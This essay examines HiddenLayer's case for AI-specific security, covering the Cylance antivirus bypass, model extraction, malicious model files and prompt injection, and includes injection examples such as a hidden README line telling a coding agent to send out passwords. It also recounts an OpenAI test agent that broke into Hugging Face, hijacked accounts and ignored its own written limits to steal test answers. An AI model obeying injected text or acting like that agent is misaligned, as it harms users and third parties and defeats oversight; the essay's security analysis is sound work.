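# HiddenLayer's "security for AI" argument: are AI models an unprotected target?

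## HiddenLayer's argument and the 2019 incident behind it

HiddenLayer is a company in Austin, Texas, that sells software for protecting artificial intelligence from attack. Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard founded it in March 2022 and launched it on 19 July. All three had worked at Cylance, an antivirus maker that pioneered the use of machine learning against malicious software. Older antivirus programs looked mainly for known fragments of code, while Cylance relied on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from the data it trained on. Sestito led threat research there, according to HiddenLayer's company history. Ballard took malware apart and worked with data scientists on the main antivirus product, according to his company biography. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported in September that the company would spend its new money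 on protecting AI coding agents, but its basic argument dates from the launch.

HiddenLayer calls its field "security for AI", which means protecting AI models from people who try to fool them, copy them or corrupt what they learn. The term is easy to confuse with the use of AI in security, such as an antivirus program that spots malware with a model. Cylance's product involved both, because outsiders could attack the model that guarded customers' computers. Sestito said in an interview for SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform* that whoever gets past the model gets past the whole security product, potentially at every customer.

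### Four kinds of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and of defences against them. Sestito listed four kinds of attack in the 2022 interview. The examples of poisoning, extraction and evasion given here come from *ATLAS* (2026), MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, first released the catalogue in 2021.

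Inference means studying a model's inputs and outputs to learn how it reaches its decisions. Someone who submits the same loan application twenty times, changing one answer each time, can work out which answers the lender's model weighs most.

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, a group of users bombarded it with abuse until it became abusive too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

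Extraction means copying a model, or private data held in it, by querying it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public versions of Google Translate and two other translation services to build a replica that translated almost as well.

Evasion means changing an input so that the model misjudges it. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security wrote malicious emails that the security company Proofpoint's filter scored as acceptable.

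The categories overlap. Sestito described both extraction and evasion as forms of inference, and the Proofpoint case shows why. The researchers built a copy of the filter's model, studied it, and used what they learned against the live system.

### The argument in five steps

The numbering below is a reconstruction, since the launch release is marketing and contains no numbered argument. Each step includes the words from HiddenLayer (2022) that support it.

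1. *Models are valuable property.* HiddenLayer wrote of the models companies use "behind their most important products". Todd Weber of Ten Eleven Ventures, the investor that led its first funding round, called such algorithms the new "crown jewels".
2. *Outsiders can attack them.* Once a company exposes a model's inputs and decisions to the public, attackers can "reverse-engineer the IP to steal trade secrets" and tamper with working systems.
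3. *Ordinary security misses such attacks.* Companies create weaknesses in their models without knowing it, and for these "there are no known commercially-available security controls".
4. *Attackers exploit this or soon will.* "Bad actors have taken notice", the company wrote, and it cited a forecast by the analyst firm Gartner.
5. *So AI needs its own security products.* HiddenLayer presented its own as "purpose-built" for attacks on machine learning, and as the first and only one of its kind.

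The conclusion depends most on steps 2 and 3. If outsiders could not attack models, there would be nothing to defend against, and if existing tools caught the attacks, nobody would need new ones. Step 4 mostly affects timing. A weakness that no criminal uses may still deserve attention, but a buyer can reasonably give it lower priority than the ones criminals use every day. Step 1 matters less, although it comes first, because a model that cost little to build can still do great harm by failing if it controls which files may run on a hospital's computers.

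The fifth step does not follow from the first four. A model's developer could respond to an attack by retraining the model or by putting older kinds of checks behind it, and neither requires a separate product from another company. HiddenLayer's argument therefore also depends on the premise that a separate product would catch attacks the developer's own measures would miss. The release describes how HiddenLayer's product works but gives no detection rates. In it, HiddenLayer supports the premise mainly with its founders' experience. Sestito said they had led the "relief effort" after someone attacked Cylance's model "directly through our product", and had concluded that any company putting models in its products would face the same problem.

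### The Cylance bypass

BlackBerry bought Cylance in 2019 for $1.4 billion. Cylance's main product, CylancePROTECT, scored each program file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Part of its appeal to buyers was that its model could recognise previously unseen malware and needed only occasional retraining.

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, wanted to know how well a defence built almost entirely on AI would withstand a determined attacker. They chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to obtain, Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They bought a copy, reverse-engineered it, and found that the model gave great weight to text from one harmless program, an online game. When they attached that text to malware, the model rated it safe, even though the malicious code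 was unchanged. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that crippled hospitals around the world in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week in total.

The pair published their findings in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* on 18 July 2019, without warning Cylance first. They did not consider what they had found a software vulnerability in the usual sense, but they did withhold the game's name.

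Most of the published success rates describe the same test. Skylight reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. On a wider set of 384 malicious files, Vice reported a rate of about 84 per cent. A refinement raised this to 88.54 per cent, or 340 files, which Skylight's summary gave as "close to 90%". Two weeks later the CERT Coordination Center, a body that publishes warnings about software flaws with US government sponsorship, issued an advisory. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) put the reported rate at approximately 85 per cent, and also gave a figure of 50 per cent from Cylance's internal testing. The advisory doesn't describe Cylance's sample, so it is unclear whether the company tested harder malware, a weaker version of the method or an already improved model. Even at the lower figure, an antivirus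 program that passes half of all malware after one simple alteration has failed badly, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that the attack would take little effort at either rate.

Cylance disputed the word "universal". In a statement updated on 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said that the technique allowed someone to get around one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". The company was right that the technique wasn't universal, since 44 of the 384 files still failed to pass even after Skylight refined it. Its point about a single component is less reassuring, because Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the AI took precedence over the product's signatures (patterns that match known malware) and hand-written rules. Skylight had also run its altered files on a machine with CylancePROTECT switched on, and no other part of the product stopped them once they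 began to act.

SearchSecurity reported that Cylance added controls to detect tampering with the file features that the model measures, adjusted the model to detect when a few features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance sent the fix to customers automatically and told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully dealt with the problem. The Center expected the patch to defeat the particular text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to try something similar. It inferred this from successful attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether program files behave the same way. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber released the details it had withheld in July and said that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but that it had been unable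 to check the business edition.

### The incident as evidence

The Cylance case is strong evidence that outsiders can attack a model in use. Two people who described themselves as "not AI experts" bypassed a leading product in about a week, starting from a copy that anyone could buy. Once they had found the weakness, an unskilled attacker could have reused it. A Kaspersky model was also vulnerable. MITRE lists a 2021 exercise in which the company's own researchers got most of their altered malware past it.

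The case is much weaker support for the claim that ordinary security misses such attacks. Cylance's scanner missed them, but Cylance had let its model's verdict override the older checks. Skylight recommended bringing those checks back and using the model mainly for unfamiliar files. The CERT Coordination Center likewise advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and customers to inspect files at the network or mail server as well. These are all ordinary security measures, and since the malicious code in Skylight's files was intact, a signature written for that code would probably still have matched it.

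HiddenLayer's company page, still in use in 2026, traces the company's origin to a "real-world adversarial artificial intelligence attack" in which "attackers" exploited Cylance's model and could produce files able to "infect every Cylance customer". The page does not name Skylight, but the year, target and method all match. It also does not make clear that the attackers were researchers who published their results under their own names, or that the files might have infected every customer but are not known to have done so. *MITRE ATLAS* (Avendano, 2023), a post on the company's site, is clearer, calling the episode a "real-world case study" and attributing it to researchers.

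MITRE sorts the cases in its catalogue into incidents and exercises, and it lists the Cylance bypass as an exercise by Skylight Cyber. The sorting is not perfectly strict, since one listed incident involved researchers who got into badly configured systems at the facial recognition company Clearview AI. But other incidents are clearly crimes against models. In one, two people in China deceived a tax office's facial recognition system and fraudulently collected $77 million. HiddenLayer could have cited that case as better evidence that criminals attack models than the Cylance bypass, which its founders lived through.

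Within months, criminals used something resembling Skylight's trick. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) described samples of two widespread malware families that contained passages from news stories about Donald Trump. Vitali Kremez, a researcher at SentinelLab, said the harmless text was meant to get the files past machine-learning scanners. By March the same malware had switched to news about the coronavirus, according to TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection*. But BleepingComputer reported that malware makers commonly borrowed innocent text from books and articles, hoping that scanners had it on a list of approved material. The news passages were also not the text that Skylight had found to work on Cylance. None of these reports connects the criminals to Skylight's research or identifies a Cylance customer who was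 harmed by it. They support only the narrower conclusion that people who write malware think about how models classify files and make a small effort to mislead them.

Sestito went further in a 2023 podcast, Genealogy of Cybersecurity's *Innovation Sandbox Winner, Hidden Layer, on ML System Attacks and MITRE Atlas*, saying with "absolute confidence" that attacks on models were already widespread. He said the public heard little about them because they are quiet, unlike ransomware, and because victims had no strong duty to disclose them. Both explanations are plausible, but they would also explain why the public heard little if such attacks were rare. The only named victim he described in that interview was Cylance.

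The incident is also a poor example of the attacks that HiddenLayer's first product, Machine Learning Detection and Response, was built to detect. The product watched the inputs and outputs of a model in use for patterns that suggest an attack. Skylight's preparation produced no such traffic, because the researchers worked on their own copy of Cylance's software and could score as many files as they liked without querying a model that Cylance or its customers were watching. Sestito described this approach in the podcast, saying that an attacker can copy a model, build the attack out of sight, and go live only when sure that it will work. MITRE likewise calls attacks prepared offline "difficult to mitigate".

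A monitor might have detected the attack later, when altered files began to arrive on customers' machines. Each file would have carried the same odd block of harmless text, and software that compared many files could in principle have detected the repetition. But the monitor would have needed access to the scoring on those machines, and Cylance's own fix did a similar job inside the product by checking files for tampering before the model scored them. Traffic monitoring provides more evidence when a model stays on its owner's servers and outsiders can reach it only by sending queries. The Berkeley researchers who copied the translation services had to request a great many translations, and a monitor could have recorded those requests.

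## Models as property and as targets, from classifiers to agents

Since 2022 HiddenLayer has sold protection first for companies' own classifiers, then for rented language models, and then for agents, which are language models that can act through tools. Its claims that models are valuable property (step 1) and that outsiders can attack them (step 2) mean something different for each of these.

### A company's own classifier

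HiddenLayer launched in July 2022 with Machine Learning Detection and Response, a product designed for companies that had built their own models, such as a bank that scores payments for fraud. The claim that models are property is easiest to accept for models like these. Todd Weber, speaking to SecurityWeek, compared algorithms "at the very center of a company's competitive advantage" to crown jewels. Such a model costs a lot to build, and extraction lets a thief copy it without breaking into anything.

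Suppose a company spends $2 million building a fraud model and sells access to it at one cent per query. A rival sends it 500,000 made-up payments, records the score for each, and trains its own model to produce the same scores. The queries cost the rival $5,000, or 0.25% of what the company spent to build the original.

The company still has its model, though, so it has not lost $2 million. The rival has not gained that much either, because its copy lacks much of what made the original worth paying for. The rival has no record of which payments were fraudulent, so it can check whether a score matches the original's but not whether the score is right. The copy will be least reliable on kinds of payment that the 500,000 queries left out. It will also become less accurate as fraudsters change their methods, and while the company can retrain its model on new cases, the rival has to buy another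 batch of answers.

The copy may be worth more to a fraudster than to a competitor. To get stolen cards past the model, a fraudster only needs a copy good enough to practise on, like the one the researchers built of Proofpoint's email filter. If practice gets 100 extra payments of $500 through, the fraudster takes $50,000 after spending $5,000. But that loss comes from the fraud, and its size doesn't depend on what the model cost to build.

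The strength of step 2 also depends on who can query the model. A company that sells scores will answer any paying customer. But if a bank scores only its own customers' payments, a fraudster has to attempt a real payment for each query, and learns only whether it went through. Half a million such attempts would be slow, expensive and hard for the bank to overlook. Step 2 is therefore strongest for models that return detailed results to strangers, and for models that ship inside a product, as Cylance's did.

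### Model files that carry malware

HiddenLayer soon added a second product, ModelScanner, which inspects model files. SiliconANGLE's *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models* (2022) reported on 25 October that the company had combined it with its original monitor on one platform. Many companies download a model from a public repository and adapt it instead of training one from scratch. This saves a great deal of time and money, but it means opening a file from someone they don't know.

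A model file consists mostly of numbers learned in training. Some file formats, including pickle, a common Python format, also store commands that the computer runs to reassemble those numbers when it opens the file. An attacker can add a command that installs malware. The model may still work as advertised while the malware runs with all the access of the person who opened the file.

HiddenLayer's monitor was poorly suited to catching malicious model files, because such a file does its damage when it loads, before anyone queries the model. In an undated datasheet, HiddenLayer wrote that its scanner searches pickle and six other file types for malicious code and known software flaws, and records each model's good state so that customers can spot later tampering. VentureBeat reported that by 2023 the company had connected the scanner to Databricks, a platform on which businesses store data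 and train models, and that the scanner checked each model there as it loaded.

The threat is real, but its size is hard to judge. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025), a report from that summer's big hacker conferences, listed malicious injections into models used by very large companies among the industry's new worries. In *HiddenLayer Solutions for the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, a post on the company's site, Bruchanski (2026) reports that HiddenLayer's own researchers have found malware in popular repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but gives no count.

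These attacks fit step 2 only loosely and hardly involve step 1. The downloaded model is often free, and the attacker's target is the computer that opens it. HiddenLayer's datasheet warns of models becoming a "launch pad for malware", a role that email attachments also play. Within about three months of its launch, the company was already selling protection against models that carry malware, as well as protection for models themselves.

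### A rented language model

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many companies wanted chatbots, but few could build a language model, so most paid a developer such as OpenAI or Google for access. On 19 March 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced AI Detection & Response for Generative AI as part of a platform "formerly known as MLDR", the initials of its original product. In an undated datasheet for the broader product, AI Detection and Response, HiddenLayer offered to protect both language models and the older kind of model.

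When a bank rents a language model, the property claim has to rest on something other than the model, because the developer bears the loss if someone copies it. The bank needs to protect the customer data it passes to the model so that its chatbot can answer questions, and the chatbot's instructions, which may include confidential rules. It also needs to protect its reputation, because customers will blame it for whatever the chatbot tells them. Most of these things were valuable before the bank had a chatbot, so they give it a reason to secure the chatbot but don't make the model a crown jewel.

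HiddenLayer still makes its older claim that models need protection from theft. Its datasheet lists model theft beside prompt injection and leaks of personal data, and theft remains a direct loss for developers of language models. The company has at least one such customer. In its September funding announcement, HiddenLayer (2026) wrote that it helps an unnamed "leading frontier model provider" secure more than 700 million weekly users.

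Prompt injection, however, makes step 2 much easier to establish. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, defines prompt injection as manipulating a model by putting harmful instructions into the data or input it takes in. A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document it has to read as one run of text. Training teaches it to give the developer's instructions more weight, but nothing guarantees that it won't obey a sentence in the document. For example, an insurer might use a chatbot to summarise claim letters. A claimant could add a line in white type on a white page, telling the chatbot to describe the claim as fully documented, and the employee who reads the summary would never see it.

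The claimant in this example needed only a way to put text in front of the chatbot, not a copy of the model, a long series of queries or any knowledge of machine learning. Someone copying a fraud model sends many similar queries, which a monitor can look for, but a prompt injection can succeed with one message, so the monitor has to judge what a single piece of text is meant to do.

In a 2026 interview on the ZeroSum podcast, Sestito discussed a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules) that HiddenLayer had published two years earlier. According to HiddenLayer's summary, the jailbreak still works on every major model, but the summary includes no test results to support this claim. There is little doubt about the broader weakness, since developers acknowledge it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, wrote that developers have "ongoing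 work to do" in defending against prompt injection.

Some security researchers think even the term "prompt injection" is too mild. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an article on Schneier on Security, argues that the term suggests one simple flaw, whereas attacks on systems built around language models now work as a type of malware. The article divides these attacks into seven stages. An injected sentence is only the start, and how far an attack can go depends on what the model can do next.

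### An agent with tools

A chatbot that obeys a malicious instruction produces bad text, while an agent may carry the instruction out. HiddenLayer's *Why Autonomous AI Is the Next Great Attack Surface* gives the harmless example of an agent asked to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo. It might compare several sites, check the user's calendar and buy the ticket without asking again. To do this it needs a browser and access to the calendar, and it can spend money only because it also has a means of payment. Anyone who gains control of the agent can use all three.

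The damage therefore depends on an agent's tools and permissions at least as much as on its model. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote in March that agents with access to a user's files and online services were blurring the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". The comparison is a good one because a company gives a trusted employee the access the job requires, and an outsider who can deceive that employee can exploit that access without stealing credentials.

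HiddenLayer adapted its products again with version 25.12 of its console, which replaced separate product names with modules, according to the company's *Learn from our AI Security Experts*. By 2026 it called the module that monitors models in use AI Runtime Security. On 23 March, HiddenLayer (2026) extended this module to agents. The software reconstructs each session so that security staff can see which data, tools and other agents an agent interacted with, and can search many sessions for odd behaviour. It looks for injected prompts, malicious tool use and data leaving the company. It can then cut off the agent's access, remove sensitive text or block the action. Sestito argued that software has to do the blocking because a compromised agent can do damage in seconds, before any person could step in.

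Agent Harness Security, which HiddenLayer released on 3 August 2026, does a similar job for agents that write code. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its memory and carries out the actions it chooses. HiddenLayer's release for the product gives an example in which a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a software project. The agent reads the README, the text file that introduces the project, which contains a hidden instruction to send the programmer's passwords to a stranger. The agent runs on the programmer's computer, so it has the programmer's access.

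The product connects to a coding agent at the points where the agent lets other software inspect or interrupt it. It can follow the whole session, including the programmer's request, the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and the outside code it installs. Purewal (2026), in *Agent Harness Security*, stresses the value of seeing these together, since a hidden instruction may do no harm until the agent runs a command much later. The product can remove a password before the model sees it, warn the agent about a poisoned document, or stop a command. Some coding agents let outside software block an action, while others let it do less. HiddenLayer says the product shows customers which controls are working on each agent.

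Purewal also says that HiddenLayer's researchers had found many ways to attack coding agents, but that the common weak point "wasn't the language model itself" but the harness. This is a striking concession from a company that began by describing the model as the target. Some of HiddenLayer's own discoveries support it. Its *Innovation Hub* lists four flaws in Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French developer Mistral, that let the agent open files or run commands without asking for the required approval. All four were mistakes in the code that checks permissions, and a model that followed instructions perfectly would not have removed them. In the README example, however, the trouble starts when the model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. The harness determines how much harm follows, so a defender has reason to worry about both the model and the harness.

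Outsiders can attack agents, and the property at risk is whatever the agent can reach. For a coding agent, that may include the company's source code and its server passwords.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to HiddenLayer's summary of the ZeroSum interview, Sestito thinks the biggest threat is bad people and companies that use AI without controls, not a model "deciding to go rogue". He said, "Every single person with a bad motivation is now a capable hacker." He also said that if bad code fired a missile, "it wouldn't be Python's fault". He held a similar view in 2022, when he told SecurityWeek that AI would almost certainly serve a good purpose as long as its makers had obtained the training data ethically and legally.

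Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) reported in September, in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, that the founders they spoke to also regarded the alarm over rogue AI as a cybersecurity problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, disagrees. She wrote in a Fortune commentary (2026) that the leading companies are trying to build machines that can outwit any human and do not know whether they will be able to steer them.

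Toner was writing soon after an attack that is hard to fit into Sestito's account. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an intruder had broken into part of the company's internal systems and accessed some datasets and credentials. An autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. Hugging Face did not yet know who was running the agent or which model it used, and reported the attack to the police.

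The agent belonged to OpenAI, which revealed five days later that it had been testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, as the programmer Simon Willison recounted. Hugging Face then reconstructed some 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July and concluded that the agent had been trying to cheat by stealing the answers to the test, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May.

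An agent that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face. None of these accounts describes an outsider tricking OpenAI's model into it, and Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models it hosts. The valuable property was a set of test answers. Hugging Face did conclude that a platform like its own has to treat the data and models it handles as a possible way in, which supports step 2. But the attacker got into a company's computers, as with malicious model files.

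Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes three dangers that are easy to confuse. AI systems can misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, attackers can feed a system input to make it do what they want, and attackers can use AI as a tool. HiddenLayer's original argument was about attackers who manipulate a system's input, while Sestito's remark about capable hackers concerns people who use AI as a weapon. For OpenAI, the events of July involved a system misbehaving without an attacker, although to Hugging Face they looked just like an attack by a hostile group.

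The case supports half of Sestito's view, because the deployment lacked adequate controls. According to Bruchanski, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model's tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and nothing independent of the model monitored what it did. But there was no bad person involved, and nobody had told the agent to break into another company. Taking a harmful course that its operators had not ordered is most of what people mean by a model going rogue. Bruchanski adds that the agent had written limits on its own behaviour into its code and then ignored them, and he concludes that the limits must sit outside the agent, where it cannot change them. That is sensible advice, but it treats the agent's own conduct as a danger, which is closer to Toner's view than to Sestito's comparison with Python.

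Bruchanski acknowledged that "no single product prevents an incident like this end-to-end", and he left problems such as excessive permissions and credentials that never expired to ordinary security. He argued that runtime monitoring would have caught the agent when it turned from its test to collecting credentials. That is plausible if the monitor had been running at OpenAI. HiddenLayer's runtime products connect to an agent's own software, so the agent's operator has to install them, and Hugging Face could not have attached one to an agent it did not operate. Hugging Face's own detection system raised the alarm, using language models to sort through security alerts, which in HiddenLayer's terms is AI for security rather than security for AI.

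HiddenLayer has made the same argument from classifiers through to hijacked agents, which is that an outsider can manipulate a company's AI and the company bears the loss. The thing of value has moved from the model to whatever the model can reach. The Hugging Face intrusion calls for a different argument, because nobody needs to have manipulated the AI, the victim may be a company that never deployed it, and the operator would buy protection partly to avoid harming others. HiddenLayer can reasonably sell one product for both purposes, because software can block a dangerous command whether a stranger's text or the model's own course of action led to it. But the two risks need separate evidence, since prompt injection gives no reason to expect that agents will break into other companies unprompted, and what OpenAI's agent did in July is not a sign that criminals are taking over agents.

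## Whether ordinary security leaves models unprotected

HiddenLayer has made both strong and mild versions of the claim that ordinary security misses attacks on models (step 3). In a letter of 1 February 2024 to NIST, the US standards institute, HiddenLayer (2024) wrote that its monitor defended "an otherwise unprotected asset", and it headed one section "Existing controls do not work to mitigate security risks in AI". *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, the company's 2026 post about a White House memorandum, makes the milder claim that traditional controls "remain essential" but were not designed with model backdoors or extraction in mind. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a trigger the attacker chose. HiddenLayer was still making the strong claim in 2026, telling security chiefs on its website that "traditional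 security can't adapt".

The strong form is wrong because several ordinary controls make a model noticeably safer. The letter's own statistics don't support it either. In a 2023 survey by Forrester Consulting and HiddenLayer, between 40% and 52% of respondents said they handled threats to their AI by hand or were still discussing what to do. HiddenLayer concluded that "most if not all AI in use today" had insufficient control or none. Even the higher figure covers only about half the respondents, and a manual process is still a control. The mild form is more plausible, but its accuracy depends on the attack.

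### What ordinary controls stop

| Attack | Ordinary control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Rate limits, access control | Slows copying and keeps strangers out | A customer who spreads queries over many accounts |
| Data poisoning | Access control on training data | Keeps outsiders from editing stored data | Bad data that the developer collected from the public |
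| Malicious model files | Code signing, isolation | Identifies the publisher and contains any malware | A dishonest publisher, or a backdoor that needs no malware |
| Prompt injection | Least privilege | Limits what a deceived agent can do | False answers, and misuse of access the agent needs |

A rate limit protects against extraction by slowing the copying. The rival that wanted 500,000 answers from a fraud model would need 500 days at 1,000 queries a day, and fraudsters would have changed their methods by then. With fifty accounts, it would need ten days. Each query looks like any other customer's, so the owner has to compare traffic across accounts to notice the copying. Access control is more effective where the owner can use it. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that even a risk-neutral security policy (one with no special aversion to risk)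 would restrict access to any model as tightly as to its training data, which a company that sells answers to strangers cannot do.

Access control also keeps intruders out of stored training data, but it would not have protected Tay, which learned from whatever the public sent it. Integrity checks, which compare a file with a trusted record of its contents, likewise work only in some cases. HiddenLayer says that a tampered model passes these checks, which is true if the tampering came before anyone made the record, or if the attacker published the record too. If someone altered the model later, a properly made check would fail and alert the customer.

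HiddenLayer's best evidence that ordinary security leaves models unprotected is ShadowLogic, a technique its own researchers developed. It hides a backdoor in a model's computational graph, the set of operations the model performs on its input. The file contains no malicious program, so an ordinary malware scanner has nothing to detect. But HiddenLayer acknowledges that its own specialised scanner does not detect a change made only to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For that case, the company recommends monitoring the model in use and keeping records of where it came from. Such record-keeping is an ordinary security control.

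Ordinary security offers more against malicious files. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, and isolation means opening the file on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing. HiddenLayer told NIST that in December 2022 it had demonstrated a way to deliver malware inside a model that many security vendors did not detect. That was a real gap, but vendors could close much of it by adding support for the file format. HiddenLayer also cites torchtriton, a fake package that reached people who downloaded a test version of the PyTorch toolkit that month and stole their password files and login keys. It succeeded because an installer confused it with a genuine package of the same name, a trick that also works on software unrelated to AI.

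Ordinary security is weakest against prompt injection. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires, can limit the damage. An assistant that can read a mailbox but cannot send anything has no direct way to forward the mail to a stranger. However, an agent that books flights has to be able to spend money, and the insurer's chatbot in the earlier example had no tools but could still give the employee a false summary. Conventional software can also reject input in the wrong form, such as letters in a date field, but a malicious instruction to a language model may be a normal sentence.

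### The view that AI is software

CISA has argued that existing security practices should apply to AI. In an August 2023 post on the agency's blog, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system". They wanted its makers to begin with the practices other software companies already follow, from planning a product to retiring it. For example, they recommended that programs that open model files guard against hidden commands, and that flaws in AI get identifiers in the same public lists as other flaws.

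They acknowledged that AI has security problems of its own. They wrote that a road sign altered to make a car misread it is in practice a different problem from the bad input that programmers normally check for. But they thought such problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the computer that runs it, and attackers already know how to do that.

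CISA kept to this position in later guidance, repeating in its AI roadmap that "fundamental security practices still apply" (CISA, 2025). Spring (2024) told a NIST workshop that CISA and 17 partner organisations had explicitly included AI in their advice on secure design. Another CISA publication describes red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) as an extension of established software testing.

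Lai and Spring's point about the easier route is persuasive for a classifier on a badly maintained server. It is less persuasive for an agent that reads email from strangers, because emailing it a hidden instruction may take less effort than breaking into any server. If so, a company has reason to address this AI-specific weakness before the rest of its security is perfect.

HiddenLayer's best reply concerns Cylance. HiddenLayer's letter says Cylance met three recognised standards when Skylight's researchers fooled its model: SOC 2 for handling customers' data, FedRAMP for selling cloud services to the US government, and PCI for payment cards. "None. I repeat NONE" of Cylance's controls, HiddenLayer wrote, stopped the attack. This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a model is safe. The standards mostly concern a company's systems and the data they hold, and Skylight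 didn't have to break into Cylance's systems. But Lai and Spring wanted manufacturers to design and test the product itself for security, not just obtain certificates, and Cylance's eventual fix was a change of that kind.

In the letter, HiddenLayer also compares AI with earlier changes in computing. It wrote that many existing controls stopped working when companies moved from mainframes to personal computers, and later to the cloud. The comparison supports the mild claim better than the strong one. Companies needed new tools for the cloud, but they kept using passwords, encryption and limits on access. HiddenLayer itself doesn't settle on either claim, writing that existing tools "will not work or will not work sufficiently".

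The analyst firm Gartner had already taken a middle position. Moore (2021) wrote in *How to Make AI Trustworthy*, on the firm's website, that most attacks on normal software also work on AI, but that poisoning and model theft were new threats that called for extra measures. A month before HiddenLayer's launch, the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan (2022) recommended a full set of conventional controls and AI-specific measures, such as training models to tolerate hostile input. HiddenLayer wrote something similar in 2026.

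### The 30% forecast

Step 4 is the claim that attackers exploit these weaknesses or soon will. The only figure for it in the launch release came from Gartner. HiddenLayer wrote that, according to Gartner, 30% of all AI cyberattacks in 2022 would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples (inputs altered to fool a model). The forecast appears in Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), where it covers the period "through 2022". It was therefore at least two years old when HiddenLayer cited it, and Gartner gave no data to support it.

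The forecast is a share of an unstated total, so it can't be used to estimate the number of attacks. It would be correct if three of ten AI cyberattacks fit the description, or 3,000 of 10,000. Gartner also did not define an AI cyberattack. The same page discusses criminals who use machine learning to write convincing phishing emails, so the total probably includes attacks made with AI. If so, Gartner expected most AI cyberattacks to be different from the ones HiddenLayer was selling protection against.

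Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, overstated the figure by reporting it as 30% of all cyberattacks, which would have been an enormous number. In a newer forecast, Gartner (2026) expects over half of successful attacks on AI agents to exploit weak access control and prompt injection by 2029, but again doesn't estimate how many attacks that will be. Weak access control is an ordinary security weakness and prompt injection is peculiar to language models, so CISA could cite the forecast as readily as HiddenLayer.

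### HiddenLayer's surveys

HiddenLayer has published a yearly survey since 2024. Its releases describe the results in the company's words and omit the questions. The table's last column covers shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without the IT department's approval.

| Year | Respondents | Breaches | Shadow AI a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 IT security and data science leaders | 77% "identified breaches to their AI in the past year" | 61% |
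| 2025 | 250 IT leaders | 74% "definitely" knew of one in 2024 | 72% |
| 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | No total in the release; 31% did not know | 76% |

HiddenLayer's year-to-year comparisons do not match its earlier figures. In its 2025 release, HiddenLayer called the 74% a rise from 67% the year before, but the figure that HiddenLayer (2024) had published was 77%. Depending on which figure is right, the breach rate rose by seven points or fell by three. The 77% may have included companies that only thought they had probably had a breach, though HiddenLayer does not say so in either release. HiddenLayer makes a clearer mistake in its 2026 release, where it compares the 76% for shadow AI with "61% in 2025" and calls the 15-point increase one of the largest shifts in the data. The 61% came from 2024. The 2025 figure was 72%, so the increase is four points, and the wording of that result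 also changed.

It is also hard to see how so many companies could be sure they had been breached. In 2025 only 32% of respondents used a technology solution to deal with threats to their AI. Even if all of them had detected a breach, at least 42% of all respondents must have known "definitely" of one without such a tool. Some may have found out another way, such as when an ordinary antivirus program caught malware in a downloaded model, but that would count against the claim that ordinary security misses these attacks. *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025* (Pearcy, 2025) adds that 98% of respondents believed they had probably had a breach.

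HiddenLayer gives two sample sizes for 2026. The release says 250 respondents, while HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the report, advertises research from "500+ security professionals" without a breakdown. The 250 is the better figure because the release ties it directly to the survey and it matches the previous year's sample. The larger figure might combine the two years or include people who contributed in other ways. A sample of 500 would reduce random error but would not make the questions clearer.

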